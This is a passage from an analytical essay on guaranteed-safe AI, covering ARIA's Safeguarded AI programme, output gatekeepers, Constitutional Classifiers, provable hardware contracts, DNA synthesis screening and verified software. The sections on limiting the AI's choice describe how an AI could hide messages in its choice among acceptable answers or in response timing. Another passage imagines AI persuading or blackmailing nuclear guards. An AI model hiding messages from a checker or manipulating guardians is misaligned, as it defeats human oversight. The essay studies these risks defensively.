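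Safeguarded AI, the programme that Ammann now directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began as an ambitious attempt to build such a system. Its first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. His original 2024 thesis for the programme divides the work among several copies of one advanced model. Some copies, limited to roughly human ability, help experts turn scientific papers and data into a world model, and help the public's representatives turn their views on risk into a specification. Humans review every change. Another copy, which may be far more capable than any human, becomes the system that does the work. A search then looks for a proof that this system is safe enough, and a formally verified checker accepts or rejects the proof.

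This plan mainly checks a whole system before deployment, while Omohundro's gatekeeper checks each output. Guaranteed-safe AI includes both, and the choice affects what a given limit means. The thesis offers this specification as an example:

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, and would not be harmed if it did nothing) < 1/10,000.

This is the but-for test, with inaction as the comparison. In the invented example from the discussion of probabilistic readers, ten malicious people a year ask for an output that raises each one's chance of causing a catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points. A single output adds a risk of about eight in a billion, so a gatekeeper that applied the limit to each output would release it. Over a year, however, the system adds a risk of nearly 8%, so a verifier that applied the same limit to the whole deployment would reject the system.

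A revised version of the 2024 thesis relaxes the standard of proof to allow estimates that would converge on the right answer if the computation ran long enough, provided the system also searches for worst cases. These estimates belong to the seventh level of verifier in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, just below the levels the paper counts as strong. A gatekeeper has to decide after a finite time, when such an estimate could still be wrong.

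### What the ARIA theses say about misuse

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wrote that his programme's machine-learning work, if successful, "would substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce the risk of accidents. He didn't explain how, but a method for making an AI reliably meet any specification would presumably also work for malicious specifications.

His remedy was to control the technology. The machine-learning team would work in a secure environment under strict confidentiality agreements, and a diverse board would decide what to publish or release. He also proposed a "sociotechnical gate", where groups of stakeholders would discuss acceptable risks and decide whether each new deployment, release or publication should go ahead.

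Such a gate could keep a dangerous system off the market. But it applies to systems and releases, and neither 2024 version of the thesis has a rule about who may give a deployed system its tasks. It is fairly obvious that the grid's operator would do this for a grid controller, but much less obvious who would do it for a system that finds flaws in software.

The revised version adds that specifications should focus on "harm that might be caused from within the system itself". An intruder who reads a correct report and then attacks a plant causes harm from outside the system. An appendix models a race between two AI developers and mentions the balance between accident risks and misuse risks, but the model's eight outcomes differ only in who wins, whether the winning design is safe, and whether there is an accident. If an AI causes no accident but gives an intruder what he needs, the outcome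 still counts as "aligned".

In version 2.0, from May 2026, Ammann wrote that AI had progressed faster than expected and that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become "less likely". Under this version, the programme cancelled its machine-learning area, moved the £18 million set aside for it into modelling and verification tools, and turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

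Version 2.0 doesn't mention the misuse of outputs and has no rule about who may set tasks. It does include questions about how specifications can reflect the views of the people they affect and how institutions can remain accountable for the technology. The 2024 warning about misuse concerned the machine-learning area and disappeared along with it. The new tools are open source by default, so anyone will be able to write specifications for them. In her reply to critics, Ammann does hope that securing critical infrastructure will make it harder for "rogue human or AI actors" to cause havoc. But the theses leave open how a gatekeeper should treat a harmless-looking request from a malicious person.

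### Limiting the domain

One way to avoid the problem is to build a gatekeeper for a single narrow job. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a gatekeeper that keeps AI agents within agreed guardrails for a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

An AI controller for Britain's grid might propose how much power each station should produce over the next five minutes. The gatekeeper would use a model of the grid to check that the load on every line stays within its limit and that the frequency stays within the legal range, which is normally half a hertz either side of 50 hertz. If both do, the equipment carries out the instructions. Nobody has to interpret the output, so no reader can use it for something else.

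This works for a certain kind of output. It also fits Dalrymple's criteria for early applications, which include a solid scientific understanding of the domain and behaviour that engineers can predict in principle. People still choose what the controller is for, so a malicious operator might ask it to black out a city. But the specification can require that every district keeps its power supply, and a proof that the controller meets this requirement would hold whatever the operator asked for.

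The restriction is weaker when it limits only the subject of the output, not its form. Dalrymple's list of possible applications includes planning a transmission network years in advance, and Ammann's includes planning tools and scientific models that help people make decisions. People have to read these outputs. A long-term plan for strengthening a grid would probably show where the grid is weakest, which is useful both to the engineers and to anyone who wants to damage it.

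A gatekeeper that releases only power-station settings would never release the flaw report, since no combination of settings can express it. This prevents the intruder from misusing the report, but it also keeps the report from the first utility, which needed it to repair its plant.

Ammann argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of tasks. That may be true, and safe controllers for grids, supply chains and clinical trials would make the world much better off. But as the applications expand to include reports, designs and explanations, people have to read the outputs again, which brings back the risk that they cause a catastrophe by acting on them.

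### Limiting the content

A gatekeeper can also limit what an output contains. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a toxicity limit for automated medical research. The AI would propose a candidate drug with a proven bound on how much it could harm the human body, and the gatekeeper would discard any candidate whose bound was too high.

If the bound covers every dose and every way of taking the drug, it also covers misuse, because it holds regardless of who obtains the drug or why. But many useful medicines would fail such a test.

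Even then, the bound protects people only from the molecule as released. Somebody might use a harmless molecule to make a harmful one, so the specification would also have to cover what a chemist could do with it. A research system also produces explanations, and a detailed explanation of why it rejected a candidate as too dangerous could do more damage than all the molecules it released. The gatekeeper would need to limit those explanations too, which it couldn't do by measuring toxicity.

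The flaw report has the same problem. How much damage it can do depends on how many plants still have the flaw. On the day the AI finds the flaw, every plant that runs the software is exposed. Once all of them have made the repair, the same report is harmless. A gatekeeper could hold the report until few plants remained exposed, but then the report might never be released, because the utilities can't repair a flaw that nobody has told them about.

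The test program is easier to limit. A gatekeeper could check the proof described earlier, which shows that the program only reads information from an installation. But an intruder could still use the program to find vulnerable plants.

### Limiting the AI's choice

The uniqueness proof that Ammann proposes against hidden payloads limits the AI instead of the subject or the content. To see how much an AI could hide without it, suppose 1,000 different grid schedules meet the specification. The AI can choose any of them or decline to answer, which gives it 1,001 options, so its choice can convey up to

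log₂(1,001) ≈ 10 bits.

A controller that issues a schedule every five minutes makes 288 choices a day. Together, these choices could carry about 2,870 bits, enough for a message of roughly 360 characters, even if every schedule passed the gatekeeper.

A proof of uniqueness prevents this. Let φ(*x*, *y*) mean that *y* is an acceptable answer to the question *x*. The AI has to prove that

φ(*x*, *y*) holds, and for every *y*′, φ(*x*, *y*′) implies *y*′ = *y*.

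If a task has a unique answer, the AI can choose only whether to give it, which conveys at most log₂(2) = 1 bit. Engineers can often rewrite a task so that it has a unique answer. For the grid, they could ask for the cheapest safe schedule and set a rule for breaking ties.

One commenter under her article points out that the time an answer takes could also convey information, so a gatekeeper would presumably have to control when answers leave as well as what they contain. Another asks what fraction of economically valuable work allows proofs of this kind. This matters because a problem like finding the cheapest schedule can have a single solution, but a report can be worded in countless ways.

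Even if engineers solved both problems, the limit would apply only to what the AI can add by choosing among answers, not to what a person can do with the right answer.

An answer can pass a checker and still enable harm, as encryption shows. One widely used method relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy, while recovering them from the product is, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard. Suppose somebody gives an AI a 617-digit product of two such primes and asks for the factors, smaller one first. A checker can quickly confirm that both numbers are prime and multiply to give the product. Because only one answer is correct, the AI can choose only whether to give it, which is at most one bit of freedom, and cannot hide anything in the answer. But whoever receives the factors may be able to read private messages that the encryption was supposed to protect.

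In information theory, this answer contains no new information, because the question already determines it. This is why the one-bit limit doesn't capture the danger. Information theory measures what is new to a reader who can work out everything that follows from what they know. A real intruder asks the AI because he can't do this, and the AI helps him by doing that work for him. Uplift can therefore be enormous even when the AI has no choice about what to say.

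To apply the uniqueness requirement to the control software, engineers would have to replace the open-ended report with a question that has one answer, such as which line of the program is the first to contain a certain type of error. The AI would reply with a line number or decline. The first utility's programmers could use the number to find and repair the error, but the intruder could also use it to find the error and study it. The number would help him less than the full report did. A novice might not know what to do with it, but it might be all the help needed by an expert who had been searching thousands of lines of code.

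### Classifiers already in use

AI companies already check outputs before people see them, but with statistical models rather than proofs. For Anthropic's version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu et al., 2025), researchers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to allow and to block, with a focus on weapons of mass destruction. A language model uses the list to generate a large set of examples, which the researchers use to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the AI writes it and can stop it partway through.

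The researchers tested the system on 10,000 artificially generated prompts that sought forbidden content. The model blocked 14% of them on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. On a sample of ordinary traffic, the system with classifiers refused 0.38 percentage points more requests, an increase that was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

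Anthropic's successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes a system in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic. It passes only suspicious conversations to a second classifier, which uses more computing power and reads the question and answer together. Anthropic reports that the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic and needs one-fortieth of the computing power of a simpler version that ran the second classifier on everything. Screening now inconveniences ordinary users very little. Over 10 million requests, a rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 at a rate of 0.38%.

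These results are impressive, but they measure how well the classifiers apply Anthropic's list, not how many catastrophes the classifiers prevent. A report on a software flaw isn't about weapons of mass destruction, so the system described in 2025 would probably have let it through. Anthropic could train a classifier to block such reports, but if it read only the conversation, it would also block them for the first utility.

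Theoretical work suggests that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can reliably tell harmful text from harmless text for every possible AI model.

### A measured rate and a proven bound

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis shows the difference between testing a system and proving a bound with two conditions. In simplified form, a developer who relies on testing releases the system if

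the average rate of unsafe answers over a set of test questions Q is at most *p*.

A developer who relies on proof releases it if

for *every* condition C in a family I, the probability of an unsafe result is at most *p*.

Q is a finite list that somebody wrote, while the set I can be infinite and should include every situation the system could plausibly meet. Dalrymple argues that a test that reveals no problems provides very little confidence about questions outside Q.

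For example, the classifiers in the 2025 result missed 4.4% of the test prompts, or 440 out of 10,000. Every prompt may have had a 4.4% chance of success, or 440 prompts may have always succeeded while the rest never did. In the second case, the average would be a poor guide to the chances of someone who happened to ask in one of those 440 ways, and an even worse one for someone whose prompt resembled nothing in the test. A proven bound of 4.4% for every condition in I would limit both people to at most that chance, as long as their circumstances were in I.

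Developers can combine several imperfect checks, but they need to know how the checks' failures are related. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two safeguards each fail at most once in *n* cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in *n*² cases. Two independent classifiers that each miss 4.4% of forbidden content would together miss only about 0.19%. If both learned from the same examples, they would probably make many of the same mistakes. In the worst case, the second would catch nothing that the first had missed, and the pair would still miss 4.4%. Testing each classifier separately can't show whether their failures are independent, so it can't confirm the lower figure.

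On the other hand, classifiers with measured block rates already exist. Hatfield-Dodds, in his comment under Ammann's article, calls guaranteed-safe AI "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter replies that this is unfair to a research programme less than a year old, and that reply was reasonable at the time. But Ammann herself doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots. For general text, the realistic alternative to an imperfect classifier is probably a better classifier, and it would be foolish to remove one that blocks 95% of forbidden requests just because it lacks a proof.

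Even if Anthropic could prove that its classifiers blocked exactly what is on the list, the difficulty with readers would remain, because the two-worlds argument would still apply to the list.

### Rejecting what nobody can prove safe

A gatekeeper that requires proof will reject some safe outputs, partly because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

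The proof is short in one particular case. Suppose engineers had a checker that could always determine whether a program ever changes a plant's settings.

1. Take any program P, and suppose we want to know whether it eventually stops or runs forever.
2. Write a new program that simulates P in isolation and, if P stops, changes one of the plant's settings.
3. The new program changes a setting exactly when P stops, so the perfect checker's verdict on the new program tells us whether P stops.
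4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. The perfect checker therefore cannot exist.

Any real checker must sometimes approve a bad program, reject a good one, or fail to reach a verdict. A gatekeeper has to avoid approving bad programs, so it rejects whatever it can't confirm in time. In a grid controller, the trusted backup described earlier can then take over. A system that gives advice usually falls back on giving none. That is safe when the advice was dangerous, but it leaves the first utility exposed if the gatekeeper blocks a report the utility needed.

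Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular one. The AI could write the test program in a language with no command for changing settings, which would make the proof easy. Omohundro points out that chip designers similarly follow design rules that guarantee their chips will behave as intended. The programme's planned checker would also explain why a proof had failed, so the AI could revise its work and try again. The number of safe outputs the gatekeeper wrongly rejects therefore depends on how good the AI is at writing outputs it can prove safe.

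Better proofs won't help with dual-use outputs. If a gatekeeper rejects a safe test program because nobody has found a proof that it's safe, a more capable AI might find one later. But the gatekeeper rejects the flaw report because the world model includes an intruder who would use it to attack a plant. The report is unsafe in that model, so even a more capable AI can't prove that it's safe there.

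How much usefulness people should give up for a gatekeeper depends partly on what everyone else does. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple imagined an agreement to use advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the world had adequate defences against rogue AI. On his assumptions, competing developers could rationally join if the defences were ready in less than 15 years and the restricted systems still provided more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. A gatekeeper could reject many useful outputs and still meet the 5% threshold.

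Without such an agreement, strict gatekeepers are harder to justify. If one company's gatekeeper rejects the flaw report and another company supplies it unchecked, the intruder can still get it, while an honest utility that relies on the first company may never see it. In 2026 Ammann judged that a timely consensus had become less likely. If that is right, the case for using gatekeepers this way is weaker, even if each one works as designed.

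## Checking at the machines and software that turn designs into effects

A gatekeeper controls the outputs of only one company, so a person it turns away can try another company. But a design does no harm until someone carries it out, which usually takes machines, so Tegmark and Omohundro want to build checks into those machines. If a DNA synthesiser won't make a dangerous sequence, it matters much less who designed the sequence or which AI helped.

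Checking at the machines and software that turn designs into effects is an attractive way to guard against harm caused by people acting on AI outputs. Many people have good reasons to read about a dangerous disease, but very few have good reasons to manufacture the organism that causes it, so a rule against manufacturing it prevents far fewer good uses than a rule against explaining it.

### How a provable contract works

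A *provable contract* is secure hardware that lets a device act only after checking that the action meets a formal specification. The idea generalises the "smart contracts" used on blockchains, which are programs that carry out a transaction only in the way their code specifies. For a DNA synthesiser, it might work like this:

1. People write a specification of what the machine may make.
2. The manufacturer builds in a secure chip that stores the specification and controls the machine's working parts.
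3. A user sends the machine a sequence, along with evidence that it complies. The evidence might be a mathematical proof or a digital signature from an approved authority.
4. The chip checks the evidence.
5. If the evidence is valid, the machine makes the sequence. Otherwise it can't start.

Tegmark and Omohundro call a device of this kind *provably compliant hardware*. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a plane that won't fly into buildings. The software equivalent is *proof-carrying code*, a program that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. A compliant AI chip would run only code with such a proof. A *provable meta-contract* would govern how people create and change the contracts, for instance by fixing a voting procedure.

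An ordinary contract works because people fear being taken to court, but that wouldn't stop a terrorist who doesn't care about punishment. A provable contract is supposed to make a breach physically impossible, so that even the terrorist couldn't make the machine run. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the contract's guarantees to the laws of physics.

### Six checkpoints for one attack

Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. A terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus and hires a laboratory to make it. The group then releases the virus with AI-controlled drones and uses social-media bots to spread its message. They propose six checkpoints:

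- AI systems for biochemical design would release only designs that are provably safe for humans.
- Data-centre chips would run only AI programs with a safety certificate.
- Chip factories would sell only chips with these checks built in.
- DNA synthesisers would operate only with a proof of safety.
- Drones would fly only with a proof of safety.
- Bots would be unable to manipulate the media without a proof that they were human.

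They write that this infrastructure could stop such an attack "at every stage", which may be true if the attack relies on an uncertified AI. In human-mediated harm, however, the AI has met its specification and has a sound proof, so the data-centre chips would run it and the factory would have had no reason to withhold the chips. The check on the design AI is a gatekeeper and has the same difficulties with dual-use outputs as other gatekeepers.

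The checks on drones and bots also provide less protection than they seem to. A proof that a drone will not crash or enter forbidden airspace doesn't cover its cargo unless the drone can reliably sense what it is carrying. The bots enter the scenario only after the attack, so blocking them would limit the propaganda but wouldn't protect anyone from the virus.

Most of the checking therefore has to happen in the DNA synthesiser. This is a good place for it, because a check inside the machine would still work even if the terrorists had deceived everyone at the hired laboratory about what they were making.

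### What "eliminate misuse" assumes

Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that proof-carrying AI and compliant hardware "can also eliminate misuse". To see what this would take, think of each way of getting from a design to a catastrophe as a route that passes through a series of machines. The claim is true if

for every harmful route ρ, there is a machine m on ρ that has a contract forbidding its step in ρ, and m obeys that contract.

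This depends on four premises:

1. People can specify the hazard precisely enough for a machine to check.
2. Every machine capable of the dangerous step has a contract.
3. The hardware resists tampering.
4. No harmful route avoids the machines with contracts.

The usefulness of a long chain of checkpoints depends on the fourth premise. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves quote the saying that "Security is only as good as its weakest link". Suppose each of the six checkpoints misses one attack in ten, independently of the others. An attack that has to pass all six succeeds one time in a million, while one that has to pass only one succeeds one time in ten. Attackers can choose their route, so adding a seventh checkpoint to the six-checkpoint route achieves very little.

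The second premise has become harder to satisfy since 2023, at least for AI chips. Omohundro writes in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the problem is simpler if powerful AI requires enormous data centres, which governments can regulate. But he thinks results from early 2025 suggest that even models small enough to run on a phone may be able to cause harm. If he is right, the contracts would also have to cover phones and all the chips already sold without contracts.

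For the third premise, Tegmark and Omohundro rely on sensors that detect tampering and then erase the cryptographic keys the device needs, a technique called *zeroisation*. A proof that the device detects every physically possible attack would be ideal, but they list this as a problem for future research. They also acknowledge that vandals could disable such a device by attacking it. One existing technology they cite as a starting point is Intel's SGX, a protected area inside a processor. Academic researchers had already shown in 2018 that an attack they named Foreshadow could extract secrets from it.

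Dickson raises the related problem of how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has changed it. She accepts that this works only if people can also trust the hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue more generally that there is no substitute for proof. Gödel's completeness theorem states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from them. They infer that if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI or a malicious person using one may well find. This is a good reason to want proofs, but the theorem applies only to a property that somebody has stated, about a system that somebody has described. A proof about a synthesiser can be correct and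 still leave open a route to the same harm that doesn't involve the synthesiser.

### Deciding which DNA is dangerous

Both sides have argued about these premises in most detail over DNA synthesis. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send, and some laboratories have *benchtop* synthesisers, which are small enough to use on site.

The DNA-screening system that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, described earlier, depends on a world model of how molecular structures cause disease.

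Dickson thinks nobody can build such a model in the near future. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a new virus and an entire human body over several years to predict precisely how the virus would affect someone. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof of safety for humans would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

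These objections are convincing against anyone who promises to prove that an arbitrary sequence is harmless. The proponents' best reply is that they don't need to prove this. A commenter under Dickson's article says Dickson attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made, since they had proposed synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A machine can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a human body.

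In a comment under Ammann's article, Omohundro writes that he and Tegmark had assumed the opposite kind of list, a "whitelist" of approved sequences, perhaps chosen by a biosafety board. The machine would make only the sequences on it. He adds that they "certainly weren't proposing" that an automatic system should decide which DNA is safe for humans. The 2023 paper could give that impression, because it requires "a proof of safety" before a synthesiser operates.

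The whitelist is much more feasible, because engineers would only have to prove that the machine makes nothing the board hasn't approved. But this wouldn't prove that the approved sequences are safe, because that depends on the board's biological judgements, which could be wrong. A whitelist would also be a serious obstacle to research, which often needs sequences that nobody has made before. DNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of 100 letters, and no board could consider more than a tiny fraction of them in advance.

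Instead of a list, Ammann would use the conservative test described earlier, which rejects anything that might enter human cells, including some useful gene therapies. To block fewer of these therapies, she suggests that researchers look for an antibody to neutralise each potentially dangerous protein, and that the machines reject only proteins for which no antibody can be found. Hospitals and clinics would be able to make the antibodies quickly, and a monitoring system would search environmental samples for the threats.

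Ammann calls this a "civilisational immune system" and admits it is too hard for current technology. The idea still matters because the antibodies would protect people even from something made on a machine without a contract. A plan that includes treatments therefore doesn't depend entirely on the second and fourth premises.

The following table compares the four specifications.

| What the synthesiser checks | What it wrongly refuses | What it could wrongly make |
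|---|---|---|
| The sequence is on an approved list (Omohundro) | Almost everything new | Anything the board approved by mistake |
| The sequence is not on a forbidden list (the commenter) | Legitimate work on listed pathogens | Anything dangerous that is not on the list |
| The product could not help a virus enter human cells (Ammann) | Some gene therapies and other medicines | Things that do harm in some other way |
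| The risk of harmful applications is below a bound (Dalrymple and colleagues) | Useful sequences with a risk above the bound | Anything whose risk the world model underestimates |

Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine obeys either list. The other two specifications depend on biological models that nobody has yet built.

None of the four takes account of who the customer is. A laboratory that needs part of a listed virus to develop a vaccine would get the same refusal as a terrorist. The designers could add an exception for approved laboratories, but the machine would then need reliable evidence about its user as well as about the sequence.

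### How companies screen orders now

Companies that make DNA mostly screen orders using lists of forbidden sequences. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026), they compare each order with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other sequences of concern, and flag close matches for further review. They also check who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate, and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

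The companies check customers because the risk depends partly on who is ordering a sequence and why. This is an example of the two-worlds problem, and the companies deal with it by using information that isn't in the sequence. The vaccine laboratory can therefore get its order, but the decision rests on a reviewer's judgement about the customer, which no proof covers.

Matching can miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble anything in the database. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this by using freely available AI software to design variants of harmful proteins and checking whether the screening tools used by DNA companies would flag them. They generated roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

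The four screening tools had flagged nearly all the original proteins, but Schneier reports in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* that only two did fairly well on the variants, while one had mixed results and one missed most of them. The researchers worked with the tools' developers to close the gap, and three of the four tools received updates. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier account of the project, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report that after the updates, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants judged most likely to work.

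The defenders succeeded in finding the weakness and repairing it before publishing. The remaining 3% may be less alarming than it sounds, because the team studied the proteins only on computers and nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful. But 97% is an average for designs produced with the software of the time. Like the block rates of the classifiers discussed earlier, it doesn't put a limit on what might get through in future.

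Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found in a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, that the updated tools remained effective against widely used design software. They expect the tools to become less effective as the software improves, and tools that predict what a sequence does are not yet ready for use.

Such tools would bring screening closer to what Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind, because the specification could refer to what a molecule does instead of what it looks like. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that this is feasible for proteins. The number of possible proteins is vast, but physics and chemistry allow relatively few of them to do anything, and a model could learn those constraints. The paper proposes starting with toxins, as the easiest targets, and moving on to more complex functions later. This is still a research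 plan, but if it succeeds, Dickson's demand for a simulated human body will look excessive.

### Which machines have to check

Even a perfect screening tool doesn't help if a DNA synthesiser doesn't use it, so whether the second premise holds for DNA depends largely on what the law requires.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American screening policy back to voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a framework that applied to anyone receiving federal money for life-sciences research. As a condition of the funding, recipients had to use compliant suppliers for synthetic DNA and benchtop machines, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* by ASPR, the part of the US health department responsible for emergency preparedness. An executive order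 in May 2025 then required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

A newer DNA screening policy again covers only federally funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, calls the system workable in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* but notes that Congress would have to extend it to other buyers. This is a serious gap for preventing deliberate attacks, because a condition on research grants presumably wouldn't affect a terrorist group.

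The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill now before the Senate, would close much of this gap. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require companies that synthesise genes to screen both orders and customers. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June.

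The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have put forward guidance or legislation of their own, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026). These efforts still focus on matching orders against sequences from known pathogens. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could affect other countries even without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to screen orders to sell in the US market. That could greatly increase the share of DNA orders that are screened. But the claim about eliminating misuse holds only if every order is screened, including those filled by companies with no interest in American customers.

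Benchtop DNA synthesisers are the closest existing thing to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. The 2024 framework asked manufacturers to build screening into these machines as a required step before synthesis, "in a verifiable manner", as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security put it. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) describes a free, automated system that can run on benchtop machines and keeps customers' designs private. A company might refuse to use a screening service that could see its unpublished work.

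DNA synthesis screening has much the same form as a provable contract, but with a narrower specification. The system checks for controlled DNA, which only legitimate laboratories should receive, and doesn't try to prove that anything is safe for humans. Its developers think screening may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, although advances in protein design will gradually make it less effective. The assumption about tampering is also harder to rely on with benchtop machines, because their owners have unlimited private access to them, while customers who order DNA by post never get near the equipment.

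The fourth premise fails for biology in general, since dangerous organisms also exist in nature and in laboratory collections. No check on synthesis could cover these. Screening can make some catastrophes much harder to cause, which is a very good reason to require it, but it can't eliminate the misuse of biological knowledge.

### Removing the flaw

In the running example, the plant's own control system, not a synthesiser, turns the intruder's knowledge into damage, so that system would need a provable contract.

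This approach suits software much better than biology. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to write a specification that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Programmers know what a password check should do, but nobody fully knows what a new protein will do in the body. Computers can also run a proven program exactly as written, provided the hardware works.

Verified software also avoids the problem raised by the two-worlds argument. If every plant has replaced the faulty software, no recipient can use the report to do harm, so permitting it is correct in every case. The AI's developer no longer has to guess who will read the report or what they will do with it.

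Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI "software engineer" that could help replace old programs. It would work out what a program was meant to do, agree on a specification with the people who depend on it, and write a new version with a proof that it meets the specification.

The difficult part is working out what the old software was meant to do. Suppose it accepts a certain maintenance command without a password. This might be the flaw in the report, or it might be a deliberate feature that engineers rely on in emergencies. Nobody can tell which from the code alone. Copying the old behavior exactly would preserve the flaw if it is one, but requiring a password might cause an accident if engineers need the command in an emergency. Dalrymple and colleagues are right to involve the users, but this makes the work slower than translating the code.

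Ammann is optimistic about this route and thinks verified software could let defenders leave the "cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely". Her evidence includes seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, and HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. She says HACMS showed that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs. Both projects took a lot of expert labour, but she expects AI to reduce the amount needed. In early 2025 she noted that success rates on a benchmark of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

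One sceptic in the discussion under her article agrees that better software security would be great, but says it is "not really an AI safety agenda". Another commenter replies that security and AI safety are inseparable, because a hostile state could steal a powerful model from a developer with poor security. Whether the work counts as AI safety hardly matters for human-mediated harm, because nobody can use the report to attack a plant that doesn't have the flaw, even if they got the report from an AI with no guarantee.

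#### ARIA's change of course

ARIA has moved its Safeguarded AI programme in this direction. Dalrymple gave the reason in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities his programme had planned to develop in specialised systems now seemed likely to appear soon in ordinary models.

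ARIA was about to choose a team to build the specialised systems. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. One of them suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the agency's chief executive agreed. The programme would instead expand its tools for writing specifications and checking proofs to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents. It had designed those tools mainly for physical systems such as power grids.

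Dalrymple's main idea for demonstrating the tools was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which messages pass between a network and the outside world. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent many of their signals over dedicated wires but now send them over the internet, where attackers can reach them. He cited HACMS as evidence that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure, and hoped AI would make verification faster and cheaper.

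A utility that can't afford to rebuild its control system could install a firewall in front of it instead. The flaw would still be there, but an intruder on the internet couldn't exploit it as long as the firewall's rules blocked the necessary commands. Protecting the second utility this way would take much less work than proving its whole control system correct.

ARIA presented the firewall as a plan and reported no results from it. The programme's revised thesis of May 2026 confirmed the emphasis on cybersecurity, but the case for verified software still rests mainly on older projects such as seL4 and HACMS. Those projects showed that verified software can work, but not that anyone can produce it cheaply for thousands of utilities.

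ARIA also hopes that AI companies will use its open-source tools in training, because a proof checker gives feedback that is much harder to cheat than tests. Models trained this way should write better verified software. They might also get better at finding flaws in other software, since a failed attempt at a proof often reveals exactly where a program goes wrong.

### What verified software leaves exposed

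Replacing old software takes time, and a correct report on its flaws is dangerous until every copy is replaced. Suppose 1,000 plants run faulty control software, and each year a tenth of those still using it switch to a verified version. About 590 plants would still have the flaw after five years, and about 350 after ten. The last plants to switch will probably belong to the utilities with the least money and the fewest engineers, which are also the least likely to notice an attack quickly.

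Hardware is another gap, because a proof about software assumes that the processor and sensors work correctly. If someone interferes with a pressure sensor, a verified controller may respond correctly to a false reading and damage the plant. Tegmark and Omohundro's list of open problems includes provably valid sensors and a general method for proving things about physical devices, which engineers can describe only approximately.

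People are even harder to verify. If an intruder phones an employee and tricks her into giving him her password, he has valid credentials. When the software lets him in, it still does what its developers proved it would do, which is to deny access to anyone without valid credentials.

Tegmark and Omohundro worry about a more extreme version of this. They expect that powerful AI will be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard nuclear weapons, and they think it is risky for any small group to be able to cause catastrophic damage. They propose writing the conditions for each dangerous action into secure hardware, so that a deceived official couldn't carry it out. Similar hardware at a power plant could prevent a shutdown while the district has no other source of electricity, whatever password the operator enters.

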